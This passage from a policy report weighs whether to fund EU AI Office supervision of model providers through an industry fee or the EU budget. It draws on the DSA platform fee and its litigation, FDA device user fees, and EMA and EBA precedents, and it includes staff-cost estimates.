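The Office's staff must also judge whether a risk is acceptable and advise the Commission on what to order. Outside experts can supply evidence, but the Commission has to defend the decision in court.

### The fee on large online platforms

The AI Act doesn't let the Commission charge model providers for supervision, so the Office depends on the EU budget. The DSA does charge the companies it covers. Each year the Commission estimates what it will spend on supervising the largest platforms and search engines, and divides the cost among them. Leaving out some adjustments, a company's fee is

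total estimated cost × its service's share of all the services' users,

up to a maximum of 0.05 per cent of the company's worldwide profit in the previous year. If the estimated cost is €50 million and a company has a tenth of the users, it owes €5 million. If its profit was €4 billion, it pays only €2 million and the other companies cover the rest. A company that made a loss pays nothing.

The fee raised €45 million for 2024 and €58.2 million for 2025, according to PYMNTS's *A Drop in the Bucket* (2025). It raised €54.8 million for 2026, and every company paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

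The same report shows that hiring can fall short even when money is available. In 2025 the fee paid for about 138 full-time equivalents, fewer than the Commission had expected. The Commission recruited 80 people that year, later than planned, and spent €8.1 million less on staff than forecast. Together with lower spending on contracts and equipment, this left a surplus of €15.7 million, which the Commission will take into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

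The fee has also led to years of litigation. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had estimated user numbers with data from two market-research companies (General Court, *TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). The court ruled that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, a more formal kind of legislation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, press release, 2025). It found no error in the companies' obligation to pay, and it kept the decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could replace them.

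The Commission appealed the court ruling on the supervisory fee, as Brandstätter reported in *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling* (2025). By March 2026 there were 11 cases about the fee. The companies also object to the use of whole groups' profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). In November 2026 the Commission still had not adopted a delegated act on counting users, according to The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026).

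According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, which makes at least one leading AI company, OpenAI, subject to the fee. But the fee covers supervision under the DSA and can't simply be used to pay for monitoring model changes under the AI Act.

### Fees for devices and medicines

The FDA charges medical device makers a fee for each application and an annual fee for each registered factory or other site. In the year to September 2026, a standard application for a device similar to an existing one cost $26,067, and an application for a high-risk device cost $579,272. Small companies pay less. The FDA and the industry negotiate the programme every five years, and Congress then puts it into law. In return, the FDA accepts targets, such as deciding 95 per cent of the standard applications within 90 days, not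 counting time spent waiting for the applicant.

Such targets make delays visible, but they can pressure reviewers. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines approved just before the FDA's deadlines had more safety problems later, including withdrawals. FDA staff disputed the result using the agency's own data. A target for the AI Office should therefore measure whether the Office examined each major release within a set time, without rewarding it for finding the release safe.

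The European Medicines Agency gets about 90% of its income from fees and passes part of the money to the national agencies whose experts assess each medicine. A similar arrangement could let the AI Office pay national institutes to test models, which would suit specialists who don't want to move to Brussels.

The closest European precedent is in finance, where the European Banking Authority (EBA) checks standard models that banks use to calculate how much collateral they must exchange on derivatives. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing EMIR* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted rules in May 2026 allowing the EBA to charge for this work. A&O Shearman's *EC consults on draft Delegated Regulation on EBA fees* (2026) describes a one-off fee for each new model and an annual fee for checking changes to it. These models are far simpler than language models,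 but the EU has accepted the principle that companies should pay for the supervision of changes.

### What fees did not protect at the FDA

In February 2025 the US government dismissed about 700 FDA employees who were still on probation. Press reports said that more than 200 of them worked in the device centre, including reviewers of AI devices. Industry fees paid for many of these jobs, so cutting them saved taxpayers little. Device makers protested, and within about ten days the agency began asking many of the dismissed device staff to return.

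Fees had not stopped the dismissals, because the government still controlled who worked at the agency. The fees may have helped reverse them, since the companies had paid for prompt reviews and wanted the reviewers back. In April the government cut about 3,500 more FDA jobs. It said reviewers would keep their posts, but the cuts removed policy and support staff they relied on.

A fee would give the AI Office weaker political protection than it gave the FDA's reviewers, because AI providers would have less reason to defend the Office. A device maker can't sell most new products that pose any significant risk until the FDA finishes its review, but a model provider can release an update no matter how few people the Office employs. Some providers might welcome a smaller staff.

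### A fee to pay for 100 more specialists

The Commission's 2025 average staff costs, which give a basis for estimating the fee, were €126,839 for a contract agent and €237,657 for an official or temporary agent, including buildings, IT and social contributions. These figures are higher than those in the AI Omnibus financial statement because they include social contributions. The DSA team, which combines contract agents, officials and seconded experts, cost an average of about €153,000 per full-time equivalent.

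Specialists also need computing, secure equipment, contractors and legal support. The DSA team spent about as much on these as on staff, so the last two columns below show twice the cost of staff, divided equally among 12 providers.

| 100 specialists employed as | Staff cost a year | Total cost a year | Fee per provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract agents | €12.7 million | €25.4 million | €2.1 million |
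| The same mix as the DSA team | €15.3 million | €30.7 million | €2.6 million |
| Officials or temporary agents | €23.8 million | €47.5 million | €4.0 million |

The true cost of computing could be higher or lower, depending mainly on how many thorough tests of agents the Office runs.

Charging every company the same fee would be unfair. A fee of €2.6 million is 0.013 per cent of a €20 billion turnover but 2.6 per cent of a €100 million turnover, which could discourage a small European developer from training an advanced model.

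Under the DSA's formula, large companies that earn most of their money from advertising or cloud services would pay for the supervision of specialised AI companies. If seven of the 12 providers made a loss and paid nothing, the other five would owe €6.1 million each. Under the limit of 0.05 per cent of profit, each would need a profit of more than €12 billion to be charged that much. User numbers are also a poor guide to the Office's workload, because a model with few users can still need thorough tests for biological risks.

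A fee per release would follow the workload more closely. If each provider made four major releases a year, the fee would have to be about €640,000 for each of the 48 releases. But this would charge providers for reporting changes and give them another reason to call an update minor. An annual fee based on turnover, with a low rate for small companies, would avoid that incentive.

### The case for and against a fee

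The main argument for a fee is that providers create the need for supervision, and the cost should grow with the industry. A fee can also give the Office a steadier income than the annual EU budget. A fee already supports the DSA team, which is much larger than the AI Office's staff for models.

Dependence on industry is a danger, particularly with only 12 companies paying. If the Office negotiated its budget with them, as the FDA does with device makers, they could demand lighter supervision in return. The DSA's system reduces this risk because the Commission sets the total and companies can't bargain over their bills, though they can challenge them in court. The money could also go into the EU budget first, so that no investigator's job depended on a particular company's payment.

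The practical objections are stronger at present. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to charge a fee, which could let opponents weaken other parts of the law. Most of the largest payers would be American, which would add to the risk of US retaliation. The payers might also sue, as they have over the DSA fee. The Commission has not made such fees a general policy. In 2025 it had no plans for one under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

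The EU could instead pay about €31 million a year from its budget of roughly €190 billion. This would be quicker than a fee and would avoid dependence on providers, though member states and Parliament could cut the money in any year. It seems the better choice for the first 100 specialists. A fee would make more sense later, if the number of models and the cost of testing them grew faster than the funding governments were willing to provide. Either way, the Commission would have to fill the posts, which the DSA team did too slowly in 2025 even though it already had the money.
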